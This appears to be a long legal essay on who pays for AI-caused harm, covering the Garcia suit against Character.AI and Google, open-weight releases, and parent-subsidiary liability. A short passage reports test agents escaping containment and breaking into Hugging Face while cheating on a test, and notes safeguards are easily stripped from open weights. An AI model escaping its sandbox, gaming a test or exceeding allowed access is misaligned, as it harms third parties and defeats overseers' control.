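*Garcia* is the best-known attempt to hold a much richer company liable for harm allegedly caused by an AI start-up it hadn't bought. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to take her allegations as true when it ruled on whether the case could proceed, so the history in its order is mostly her account.

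Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped develop LaMDA, a chatbot model, at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched the Character.AI app about a year later. In May 2023, Google began giving Character Technologies cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a debt that can turn into shares.

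Setzer died in February 2024. That August, the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal giving Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google rehired both founders and several other key employees, and gave up its note. Garcia sued in October.

She alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". If so, the richer firm got the people and the technology, and the start-up kept the lawsuits. But the start-up also kept its app, and $2.7 billion would pay for a lot of lawsuits if it stayed in the company. If the money went to investors instead, the effect on victims would resemble that of Larkspur's $28 billion payout. The order doesn't show where the money went.

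The court considered the shell allegation only in deciding whether it had power over the two founders, who didn't live in Florida. It gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point and didn't decide that the founders owed any of the company's debts.

Google said it had only a licence and no ownership stake in the start-up, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. That didn't end the case against it, because Garcia argued that Google was liable for its own conduct, not as an owner.

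One of Garcia's theories was that Google was liable as a component maker. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in building the part into the product and that made the product defective. The court said it wouldn't be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. But she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's computing hardware.

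Her other main theory was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia cited Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers as evidence of that knowledge. Routine business services don't count as substantial help, but she alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs.

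In May 2025 the judge let both theories and almost all the other claims go forward. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Garcia had already decided to drop Alphabet from the suit.

The law professor Eric Goldman thought the ruling was dangerous. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he read it as suggesting that any company supplying a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for harm the product causes. He warned that developers might respond by offering only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. Erdil accepts a similar drawback in return for defendants who can pay.

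The order is narrower than Goldman feared in one respect, because a developer that takes no part in designing the product is liable as a component maker only if the model itself is defective. But that may not protect developers much, because Garcia said the defect was the model's human-like manner, which many chatbots have.

Goldman also pointed out that the evidence could have changed the result. Google might have shown, for instance, that someone had fixed the problems its employees raised in 2021.

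The court never got that far, because in January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and others from families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

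A settlement doesn't establish that Google made a component, that the model was defective, or that Google knew it was. We also don't know whether the start-up could have paid alone, because the companies haven't disclosed how much each contributed. Google may have settled to avoid a trial. If it thought it had a 10% chance of losing $100 million and expected to spend $15 million on lawyers, any settlement under $25 million would have been cheaper on average. The families' gain from suing Google may therefore have come mostly from the 2025 ruling, which kept a rich defendant in the case.

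### Harm from a developer's own agents

A developer can't blame a deployer for harm caused by the developer's own use of a model. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes such a case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents internally with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to cheat on the test.

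OpenAI built the models, chose the test and set up the containment. No software firm stood between it and Hugging Face to share the blame, and no customer had promised to cover OpenAI's losses from the test. Anyone seeking damages would still have to prove their case, but they would be suing a company with far more to lose than a typical deployer.

Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may also have recovered its losses privately. The warehouse owners don't do business with Larkspur, so they would have less reason to avoid suing.

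Other developers besides OpenAI have reported this kind of harm. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. A law covering only models released to customers would miss all of these cases. Slabe proposes a new criminal offence for developers that fail to prevent serious harm, and defines deployment to include internal use.

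### Spotting a deployer that can't pay

Many deployers are private companies that don't publish accounts, so it helps to look first at what their agents control. A ten-person firm whose agents write advertisements probably can't do billions of dollars of damage, but it could if its agents controlled refrigeration or electricity.

An uncapped indemnity from a company with few assets is another warning sign. Neither Anthropic's indemnity clause nor the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the customer to carry insurance or keep a minimum amount of money. A developer that expected to need the indemnity would probably want proof that the customer could pay. If it doesn't ask for proof, it may think the risk is small or expect courts to blame only the deployer.

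Where the deployer's money goes also matters. If the software firm earned $70 million a year and paid $60 million of it to Larkspur, it would have little left to build up a reserve or make its agents safer. A start-up whose best engineers have just joined a larger firm could have a similar problem even with plenty of cash, because it might no longer have the people to fix a dangerous product.

Insurance is the best reassurance if the policy covers what the agents do and is large enough. If the software firm had a $2 billion policy on top of its $500 million, victims of the $20 billion failure would still get only 12.5 cents on the dollar.

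## Releasing model weights openly

A deployer that buys access from Larkspur has signed a contract, and victims can name the deployer in a lawsuit. If Larkspur publishes the model's weights instead, anyone can download and run the model without Larkspur knowing who they are. Open release protects a developer by making it harder for victims to win a judgment against it. Larkspur would still have its $30 billion after the release, and victims who did win could collect from all of it.

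Suppose someone downloads the model, retrains it slightly to remove its safeguards, and runs it as an agent on machines rented under a false name. The agent breaks into the warehouses and spoils the same $400 million of food and medicine.

The law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that removing safeguards takes only modest technical skill, and that research on safeguards that survive retraining has not yet succeeded. Larkspur can't suspend the attacker or recall the model. It may not have known everything the model could do, because people often find ways to get new capabilities from a model after its release.

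### What the warehouse owners would have to prove

The owners would first need to convince a court that Larkspur owed them a duty of care. Ramakrishnan thinks the ordinary duty covers open releases, even ones that earn the developer nothing. But judges can make exceptions for policy reasons. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers needn't check whether customers have valid licences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never pay for misuse, but he doesn't say how far their duty should extend.

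Foreseeability is harder to show for a general-purpose model than for a narrow one, because people can misuse it in many more ways. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack, and another that helps a malware seller send more email. He thinks neither developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. The warehouse owners would have a better case if Larkspur's own tests had shown that its model could break into industrial control systems. That gives Larkspur a reason not to run such tests. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive one of the worst side effects of tort law.

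In a product liability claim, the owners would also need to show a defect in the version Larkspur published. Larkspur would say that its version had working safeguards, which the attacker removed. The owners could reply that safeguards anyone can remove are themselves a defect. The likely answer, described in *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), is that the law can't demand permanent safeguards in a system built for others to modify.

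Product liability may not apply, since it covers only commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably covers a company that publishes weights to gain a commercial advantage, such as more demand for its other products. Product liability almost certainly doesn't cover a release with no commercial motive, so anyone harmed as a result would have to prove negligence.

Changes made after release complicate causation. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university gets a copy of a model's weights, carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient. He would hold the university liable but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The attacker's changes should give Larkspur a weaker defense, because a developer can easily predict that somebody will strip the safeguards from a published model.

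The owners must connect their loss to Larkspur's carelessness as well as to its model. If Larkspur skipped a test, the owners have to show that running it would have led Larkspur to hold the model back or protect it better. If the attacker could have used a rival's open model just as easily, Larkspur can argue that its release made no difference.

But the owners may never get that far, because they first have to show which model the attacker used. When a developer runs the model itself, its logs may contain the attacker's requests. A downloaded copy leaves no such record with the developer. If the attacker was equally likely to have used any of three open models, the chance that it was Larkspur's is one in three. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the owners would lose against all three developers, even though one of them must have made the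 model.

Courts have sometimes relaxed these rules when applying them would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In lawsuits over DES, a drug given to pregnant women, some courts let plaintiffs who couldn't identify the manufacturer recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market share. This approach would be hard to apply to open models because they differ in what they can do, whereas DES was much the same whoever made it. Free downloads are also a poor measure of market share.

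Another approach, from the federal judge Guido Calabresi, lets a jury infer causation when an accident happens and the defendant's conduct was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. This could help the owners link Larkspur's carelessness to the break-in, but they would still need some evidence that the model was Larkspur's.

### Benefits the developer can't capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Open release is an extreme case because the model is free.

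Suppose publishing Larkspur's model would be worth $1 billion a year to researchers and start-ups, and $120 million a year to Larkspur through sales of its other products. It would also create a 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion failure, or $400 million a year in expected harm. Society would gain $720 million a year overall. But under strict liability, if victims could always prove their case, Larkspur would expect to pay $400 million a year in damages to earn $120 million, so it would keep the model private. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if courts agreed the release was reasonable.

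Shavell and Gabriel Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could estimate the benefits of such a general technology. He also argues that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from removing one useful ability that exposed the developer to claims.

He also rejects a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts are less likely to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it becomes common. It is also hard to say where finding bugs in software ends and a dangerous hacking ability begins. If many models could already launch serious cyberattacks, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers.

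The difficulty of proof weakens his objection somewhat. If victims could prove only a quarter of their cases, Larkspur would expect to pay $100 million a year instead of $400 million, and it would publish the model after all. Strict liability would then deter fewer good releases than he fears, but also fewer bad ones, since every open developer's expected payments would fall by the same proportion.

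### When publishing is the cheaper choice

This discount can make the more dangerous kind of release cheaper. Suppose Larkspur could do almost as much good by offering the model through an interface. Monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a failure from 2% to 1%, and logs would let victims prove 80% of their cases.

| Release | Expected harm a year | Share of cases victims can prove | Larkspur's expected payment under strict liability |
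|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | $200 million | 80% | $160 million |
| Open weights | $400 million | 25% | $100 million |

Under strict liability, Larkspur would be $60 million a year better off choosing the release that does twice as much harm. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can correct this, because a court could find the open release itself unreasonable. Larkspur would then expect to pay $100 million a year if it published the weights and nothing if it ran a careful interface.

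That works only if courts are willing to judge the decision to publish as well as the testing before it. Weil argues that in negligence cases courts examine precautions and rarely consider whether someone should have taken up a dangerous activity at all. Ramakrishnan points to a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He is probably right that courts can judge a release decision, but a model that helps millions of people and a few criminals is a much harder case than a drug nobody should take.

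### The case for protecting open release

Researchers who study how models work internally usually need the weights, which an interface doesn't provide. Open weights can also reduce the power of a few large developers. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) stress that open tools are cheap and start-ups can modify them freely. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies.

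The security argument for open release is that defenders can use open models too. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US cybersecurity agency that security experts generally think open security tools help defenders more than they help attackers. He considers it an open question whether this is true of AI models.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that many proposed reforms would discourage open development of the most advanced models. Nobel and colleagues worry most about small projects, which lack the money or insurance to survive a lawsuit. If those projects disappeared, the big companies would become more dominant. They add that US courts might treat published weights as protected speech, which would limit any liability law. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully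 open systems from liability, while accepting that openness may increase misuse.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that special treatment for open developers revives the discredited idea that charities shouldn't have to pay for the harm they do. In his view, someone who gives a model away still has to take reasonable care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also rejects the idea that openness alone makes a model lawful or ethical.

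A negligence rule partly meets both sides' concerns, because a court can consider the benefits to research and competition when it decides whether a release was reasonable. It helps the smallest developers less, because a two-person project with an excellent defence could run out of money before trial.

### Is whoever runs the model still liable?

An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating anyone who deploys a model as if they had done whatever it does. Google would be responsible if it ran Kimi, and so would a private individual who ran DeepSeek, both of which are open-weight Chinese models. The essay concludes that companies therefore couldn't use open source to avoid the rule.

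That is reassuring when the deployer is Google. But the warehouse owners may never learn who attacked them. If they do, the attacker may live in a country whose courts won't enforce an American judgment, or may live nearby but own only $40,000, which would cover 0.01% of a $400 million loss. The rule holds the right person liable in all these cases, but the victims recover almost nothing.

It also does nothing to make Larkspur more careful, because a publisher that doesn't run the model owes nothing under the proposal. One reader of the essay pointed out that an individual could set up a limited liability company just to run the model. Another noted that the proposal wouldn't stop other people from running dangerous open weights.

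A California law in force since January 2026 covers more people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That includes Larkspur and the person who removed the safeguards. But Larkspur would blame the attacker rather than the AI, and the owners would still have to prove that the model was Larkspur's.

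### What a licence can disclaim

Open licences almost always supply the model "as is", without warranty, and disclaim liability for harm. Courts tend to enforce these standard licences against the people who accept them. If a factory downloaded Larkspur's model and the model ruined the factory's own stock, the licence could defeat the factory's claim, unless a statute overrode the licence.

Like the caps in Larkspur's contracts with deployers, the disclaimer doesn't bind the warehouse owners. Courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, but spoiled food is property damage, so the owners should be able to recover for it. A restaurant that lost a day's sales because its delivery never came probably couldn't recover, regardless of the licence's terms.

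### What the courts have decided

No court has clearly settled what a developer owes for harm done with weights it published. The suits Ramakrishnan lists are against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, over chatbots those companies ran themselves. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the new California law in September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, and California has also sued over the attack, but both cases concern OpenAI's own agents.

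Lawmakers haven't settled the question either. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. AI Frontiers names five states, including California and New York, that have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification of their models.

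### Three publishers of the same model

Imagine that the warehouse owners overcome every problem of proof and win $400 million from whoever published the weights.

| Publisher | Assets | Paid on the $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | $30 billion | In full |
| A small company | $5 million | 1.25 cents on the dollar |
| A nonprofit funded by Larkspur | $50 million | 12.5 cents on the dollar, unless Larkspur is liable too |

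If Larkspur publishes the model, its incentive to be careful depends on whether people harmed by the model can prove their claims. Larkspur has enough to lose that any change that made claims easier to prove would also make it more careful.

Victims of the small company face both problems. Making their case easier to prove would barely help them, and strict liability would give the company little reason to choose a less destructive release, just as it gave Larkspur, with $2 billion, no reason to install a cut-off. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company some reason to choose the less destructive release, because a jury might then not hold it liable.

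Whether the nonprofit protects Larkspur from lawsuits depends on who trains the model. If Larkspur trains it and hands over the weights, victims can sue Larkspur, just as they could if it had used a subsidiary. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence covers a developer that gives a dangerous model to someone without proper checks, even if the model has no defect. Larkspur could hardly claim that it didn't expect the nonprofit to publish the weights.

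If Larkspur only donates money, and the nonprofit hires its own researchers and trains the model itself, Larkspur has probably committed no tort. Victims could then recover only from the nonprofit's $50 million, while Larkspur might still gain customers from the free model. This would protect Larkspur better than a thin subsidiary, because Larkspur wouldn't own or run the organization that caused the harm. But Larkspur would have to give up real control over an expensive model, which few developers would do just to avoid lawsuits.

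An exemption like Wu's would make the arrangement more attractive, since victims might then have no claim even against the nonprofit. The European Union already exempts some non-commercial open-source software from its product liability rules. Lawmakers who copied that approach for AI models would need to consider who paid for the training as well as who published the weights.

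## What courts can undo

When Larkspur Agents causes a $20 billion failure, its $2 billion pays victims 10 cents on the dollar, while Larkspur Group keeps its $28 billion. Courts can sometimes make the rest of the group contribute. Some legal routes could recover all of the missing $18 billion, while others recover only property that Larkspur Agents gave away. Owning the subsidiary does not by itself make Larkspur Group liable, so the victims need evidence of something beyond ownership.

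### Piercing the veil

Veil piercing makes an owner pay a company's debts as if the two were one. The test varies by state. In New York, the owner must have completely dominated the company in the matter at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong against the plaintiff. Skadden's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* discusses recent appeal decisions on the second requirement. To show domination, Larkspur's victims would look for mixed bank accounts, board meetings that never happened, and parent company bills that the subsidiary paid.

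Every parent company controls its wholly owned subsidiaries, and Glynn notes that courts almost never pierce the corporate veil for that reason alone. A corporate group that keeps proper accounts will usually say it did nothing wrong by using a subsidiary.

The victims would reply that running such a dangerous business on $2 billion was itself wrong. New York's highest court considered a similar argument in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). Walkovszky had been hit by a cab belonging to a company that owned two cabs and carried the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000 a cab. Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which allegedly shared their financing, repairs and employees.

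The majority held that Carlton wasn't personally liable merely because the company's assets and compulsory insurance couldn't cover the injuries, and that if the insurance minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that owners who deliberately start a company with too little capital for its obvious risks, and then drain its profits, should pay its victims. The court let Walkovszky revise his complaint. The new version alleged that the shareholders were really running the business as individuals, and it survived.

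Larkspur Group could cite the majority's view of thin capital. But the majority also said that if a plaintiff showed that a company was only a fragment of a larger corporate business, the larger business would have to pay. Larkspur Group might have to pay under that rule, although Carlton would not have had to pay personally.

California's Supreme Court was more sympathetic to victims in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), after a girl drowned in a pool run by a company that never had substantial assets. The court treated inadequate capital as a reason to hold liable an owner who took part in the business. Plaintiffs may not get to choose between the two approaches, because an influential statement of American law points to the law of the state where the company was incorporated, which the developer chooses.

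### How often courts pierce

Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) was the first large count of veil-piercing cases. Peter Oh later built a bigger sample, and John Matheson's 2009 study looked only at parent companies and their subsidiaries. FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor* gives Oh's overall figures.

| Count | Decisions | Share in which courts pierced |
|---|---|---|
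| Thompson, all cases through 1985 | 1,583 | 40% |
| Thompson, attempts to reach a parent | 386 | 37% |
| Thompson, tort cases | 226 | 31% |
| Oh, cases through 2006 | 2,908 | 49% |
| Matheson, parents and subsidiaries | Several hundred | About 20% |

Thompson found that courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases (42%), even though tort victims never chose to deal with the company. Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found the reverse. Both found that individual shareholders were at more risk than corporate ones, which makes recovery less likely for Larkspur's victims. All nine attempts in Thompson's sample to reach the shareholders of public companies failed, so if Larkspur Group were listed on a stock exchange, its shareholders would probably be safe.

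The reasons courts gave for piercing don't help much either. Courts pierced in 159 of the 169 cases in which they found misrepresentation, but Larkspur Agents told the warehouse owners nothing. Courts also pierced in nine of the tort cases in which they found undercapitalization, which is a high rate, but there were only 12 such cases.

Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 decisions in which courts pierced the veil. In about three-quarters, the court could rationally have found that the owners deceived creditors or improperly took assets out of the company. People who never dealt with the company will usually have to argue that the owners improperly took assets. They will have little basis for that claim if the company is a subsidiary that was thinly capitalized from the start and paid only ordinary dividends.

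More recent research suggests that thin capital does matter to judges. In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2026, Douglas Barnard and Oh describe classifying 1,000 opinions by hand and predicting the outcomes of 16,202 more with a statistical model that drew partly on classifications by Anthropic's Claude. They then compared the language of opinions that pierced the corporate veil with the language of those that didn't. A 2014 study using a similar method had not listed capitalization or corporate formalities among the factors that drive these decisions. Barnard and Oh found that both were important, and that combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any single factor.

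They measured what judges write when piercing the corporate veil, not how often victims get paid. They don't report a success rate, and a judge may mention thin capital to justify a decision made for other reasons. But their result gives Larkspur's victims some reason to present the $2 billion alongside other evidence, such as large payouts or missing records.

These percentages don't measure a victim's chance of being paid. Thompson warned that many opinions go unreported, most cases settle, and many disputes never become lawsuits. For example, if 1,000 victims had losses exceeding a subsidiary's assets, lawyers might tell 900 of them that they have no case against the parent. If the other 100 sued, 60 with strong evidence might settle and 40 go to judgment, of whom 16 win. The published success rate would be 40%, but 76% of those who sued, and 7.6% of all the victims, would have received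 something from the parent.

The true chance that victims could reach a parent company's assets matters for safety as well as for compensation. If Larkspur Group thought victims might reach its $28 billion, it would have more at stake than the subsidiary's $2 billion. The $100 million of monitoring would be worth paying for under negligence if that chance were above one in six, and under strict liability if it were above 44%. Even if Thompson's 37% for parents were the true chance, it would be high enough only under negligence.

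### The parent's own acts

Victims don't need to pierce the corporate veil if they can prove that the parent, Larkspur Group, was itself negligent. The hard part of proving this is separating the parent's actions from the subsidiary's.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The government wanted a parent company, then called CPC International, to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary had owned in Michigan. The statute made the "operator" of a polluting facility liable. The court said CPC could be liable for the subsidiary's actions only if the government could pierce the veil, but would be directly liable if it had operated the plant itself. Operating the plant meant managing or directing work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

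Watching the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies were all normal for an owner. People who worked for both companies were a harder case, but the court presumed they were acting for the subsidiary when they ran its business. CPC's environmental affairs manager, however, held no position at the subsidiary and had played a prominent part in handling the plant's toxic waste, so the court sent the case back for a closer look at his role.

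*Bestfoods* interpreted an environmental statute, so it doesn't decide ordinary tort claims, but its distinction applies to them fairly well. Larkspur Group could approve its subsidiary's budget and publish a general safety policy without much risk of liability. If its chief safety officer, who has no job at Larkspur Agents, personally decided that the agents didn't need closer monitoring, victims would have a much better claim against Larkspur Group. Giving that officer a second title at Larkspur Agents could weaken the claim, even though the same person would still have made the decision.

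A parent company can sometimes be liable for harm caused by its control of a subsidiary's budget. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire sued the refinery's parent, alleging that its budget cuts had made the refinery unsafe. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it specifically directed an overall business and budget strategy, went beyond an owner's normal control in disregard of the subsidiary's interests, and could foresee the injuries. If Larkspur Group cut the $100 million of monitoring from its subsidiary's budget against the advice of the subsidiary's engineers, emails about that decision could help the victims prove their case.

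A parent can also create a duty for itself by taking on safety work for its subsidiary. Many American courts hold that a company that takes on a safety task for another can owe reasonable care to the people the task was meant to protect, at least if doing it badly makes them less safe or the other company relies on the work. If Larkspur Group's researchers test every new agent before launch, and Larkspur Agents relies on those tests instead of running its own, the researchers' mistakes could make Larkspur Group liable.

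These claims tend to fail when the parent's actions look like normal supervision, or when the records show the subsidiary's managers making the final decision. Proving who really decided can require years of internal messages. Victims can demand those messages only if their first complaint contains enough facts to survive dismissal.

### Agency

Larkspur Group would also have to pay if Larkspur Agents was legally its agent, meaning both companies had agreed that the subsidiary would act on the parent's behalf and under its control. (Whether the subsidiary sells AI agents is irrelevant.) Victims then wouldn't have to prove that anyone at Larkspur Group was careless. A principal is liable for torts its agent commits in doing what the principal authorised. If the agent is like an employee, the principal is also liable for other torts the agent commits in the course of the work.

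The best evidence of agency would be contracts that Larkspur Agents signed in the parent's name, the parent's instructions on individual jobs, and revenue that went straight to the parent. Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 48 of the 52 cases in which they described a subsidiary as an agent. Judges often choose that label after deciding that the parent should pay, so the high rate doesn't mean that agency is easy to prove.

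Most subsidiaries aren't agents in this sense, because they sign their own contracts, earn their own revenue and pay their own staff, even if the parent picks every director. A shared brand probably won't help the warehouse owners either. A company can sometimes be liable for appearing to stand behind another, but usually only to people who relied on that appearance, and the warehouse owners had never heard of Larkspur.

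### Reversing a transfer

Most American states have adopted some version of a uniform statute on fraudulent transfers, and federal bankruptcy law has a similar rule. A court can reverse a transfer that a company made intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Companies rarely admit that intent, so judges look for signs of it, such as a hidden transfer to an insider just before a lawsuit.

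Victims can also win without proving bad intent. They must show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value for what it transferred, and that it was already insolvent, became insolvent as a result, or was left with too little property for its business. A dividend meets the first condition because the company gets nothing back.

Suppose Larkspur Agents paid its parent a $1.5 billion dividend a year before the failure, leaving $500 million. Larkspur Group would argue that the subsidiary was still solvent, since an accident that hasn't happened isn't a debt. Even if a court counted the coming year's risk, it would probably count a 2% chance of $20 billion in harm as $400 million, which is less than $500 million. The victims would do better to argue that $500 million was too little for a company whose agents ran power plants. Under the uniform statute, people harmed after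 a transfer can use that argument but not the simple insolvency test.

If they won, the $1.5 billion would return and they would collect 10 cents on the dollar instead of 2.5. They still couldn't reach the parent's own $28 billion. Reversing a transfer restores only what the company gave away, so this law does nothing about thin capitalization, where the subsidiary never had enough.

Time limits also restrict which transfers courts can undo. Creditors typically have four years to challenge a transfer under state law, and the bankruptcy rule covers only transfers made in the two years before the filing. Tronox's creditors could point to liabilities that were already decades old at the spin-off, whereas a developer could pay out most of a young subsidiary's cash years before anyone was hurt.

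A bankruptcy court can also treat a parent's secured loan to its subsidiary as an owner's investment, or rank it behind other claims if the parent behaved unfairly. If Larkspur Group had lent $1.5 billion of the subsidiary's $2 billion, either decision would raise what victims collect from 2.5 cents on the dollar to 10. A loan with a fixed repayment date, regular interest and proper security is harder to challenge.

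### When another company takes over the business

After the failure, Larkspur Group might start a new subsidiary, Larkspur Automation, and move the engineers, customers and software into it. A company that buys another's assets generally doesn't take on the seller's debts. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the deal amounted to a merger, the buyer is the old company continuing under another name, or the parties meant to escape the debts.

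Larkspur Automation would fit the third exception well, because it would have the same owner, staff and business. To prove this, the victims would need employment records, customer lists and evidence of what the new company paid. But winning would let them collect only from Larkspur Automation. If it too held $2 billion, they would get at most another 10 cents on the dollar.

These claims usually fail when an outsider pays cash, because the old owners have no stake in the buyer. That may not hurt victims if the price was fair and the money stays in the old company. Some states, including California, go further and can hold a buyer that continues a product line strictly liable for defective products its predecessor sold. It is unclear how that rule would apply to a model that the buyer keeps retraining.

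A bankruptcy court can also sell a business free of old claims. General Motors sold its main business to a new company this way in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the sale didn't block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known or should have known about the defect and hadn't given the owners proper notice. Someone harmed by a model only after such a sale would have a similar complaint, since nobody could have told them beforehand that they would be harmed.

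### Are there dozens of better routes?

Sullivan & Cromwell says creditors have "dozens of more effective ways" than veil piercing, but gives no list or data. Besides direct claims against the parent, the firm's memo covers agency and statutes that make controlling companies liable. Its points about pensions and taxes matter to a pension fund or a tax authority, but not to the owner of a spoiled warehouse.

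For Larkspur's victims, the useful alternatives come down to four, and they differ in how much they could add.

| Route | Must Larkspur Group have done something wrong? | Most it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Yes, usually by misusing the subsidiary | The whole $18 billion shortfall |
| The parent's own negligence | Yes | The whole shortfall, or the parent's share of fault in some states |
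| Agency | No | The whole shortfall |
| Reversing a transfer | No, if the subsidiary got too little in return | Whatever the subsidiary gave away |
| Successor liability | No, in most cases | Whatever the new company owns |

So the remark is partly right. A claim that the parent was negligent reaches the same money as veil piercing, without asking a judge to make an exception to limited liability. It also suits cases against AI developers, whose parent companies may well have trained or tested the model. Thompson's sample contained more than three times as many contract cases as tort cases. *Bankruptcy Veil-piercing* (Georgakopoulos, 2011) considers whether tort cases are less common because victims can use product liability and employers' liability instead. If so, the piercing counts understate how often victims reach a rich defendant.

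But the alternatives don't help a victim who has no evidence against the parent. If Larkspur Agents trained and tested its own model, made its own decisions, kept all its money and was too small to pay for the harm, none of the other four routes works, and piercing probably fails too.

### Safety oversight can create liability

Larkspur Group can best protect its $28 billion by letting its subsidiary, Larkspur Agents, make its own safety decisions. But the people who understand the model best may work at the parent company, and the subsidiary may not be able to retrain the model or see every test result.

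A&O Shearman's *Disputes 101* (2026), a law firm's guide to English law, explains that regulators and customers may expect a parent to set standards for its whole group and check that its subsidiaries follow them, but that doing so can create a duty to the people those subsidiaries harm. The firm advises parents to respect subsidiary boards' independence, limit shared directors, and leave day-to-day compliance with group policies to each subsidiary. This advice may be sensible for a mining group, whose local managers know the mine, but it seems riskier for AI, because a small team at headquarters may be the only people who can recognise a dangerous model.

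To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose victims would have a 10% chance of holding Larkspur Group liable if it left the subsidiary alone, and a 50% chance if it ran the monitoring itself.

| Larkspur Group's choice | Expected yearly cost under strict liability | Expected yearly cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the subsidiary alone, with no monitoring | $76 million | $76 million |
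| Run the monitoring itself | $210 million | $100 million |

Under strict liability, central monitoring costs the group $134 million a year more than doing nothing, even though it prevents half the failures. Under negligence, the gap is only $24 million, because a careful parent owes no damages if courts judge its care correctly. Negligence therefore discourages oversight less, but it still discourages it, because a parent that reviews safety gives plaintiffs far more decisions to criticise than one that stays away.

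A&O Shearman similarly says that a large part of reducing liability is doing the job properly once a duty exists. The safest legal advice for a parent company may therefore depend on how good its safety team is, because a parent with a strong team has a better defence if it keeps control, and one with a weak team has more reason to leave control to the subsidiary.

### Parents in the English courts

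English courts rarely disregard a company's separate existence. Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, examined 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014 and found that courts did so at a low rate, which had recently fallen. As in America, they did so more often when the shareholder was an individual than when it was another company. Claimants have had more success arguing that the parent company itself was negligent.

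In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued the mining company Vedanta and its local subsidiary over pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed in England. The court said that a parent company has no special immunity and no automatic duty of care. Whether it owes a duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant part of the subsidiary's business. According to A&O Shearman, the important evidence included Vedanta's sustainability report, its safety training and its public environmental commitments. An earlier claim against Unilever failed partly because its subsidiary had written the relevant risk policy itself.

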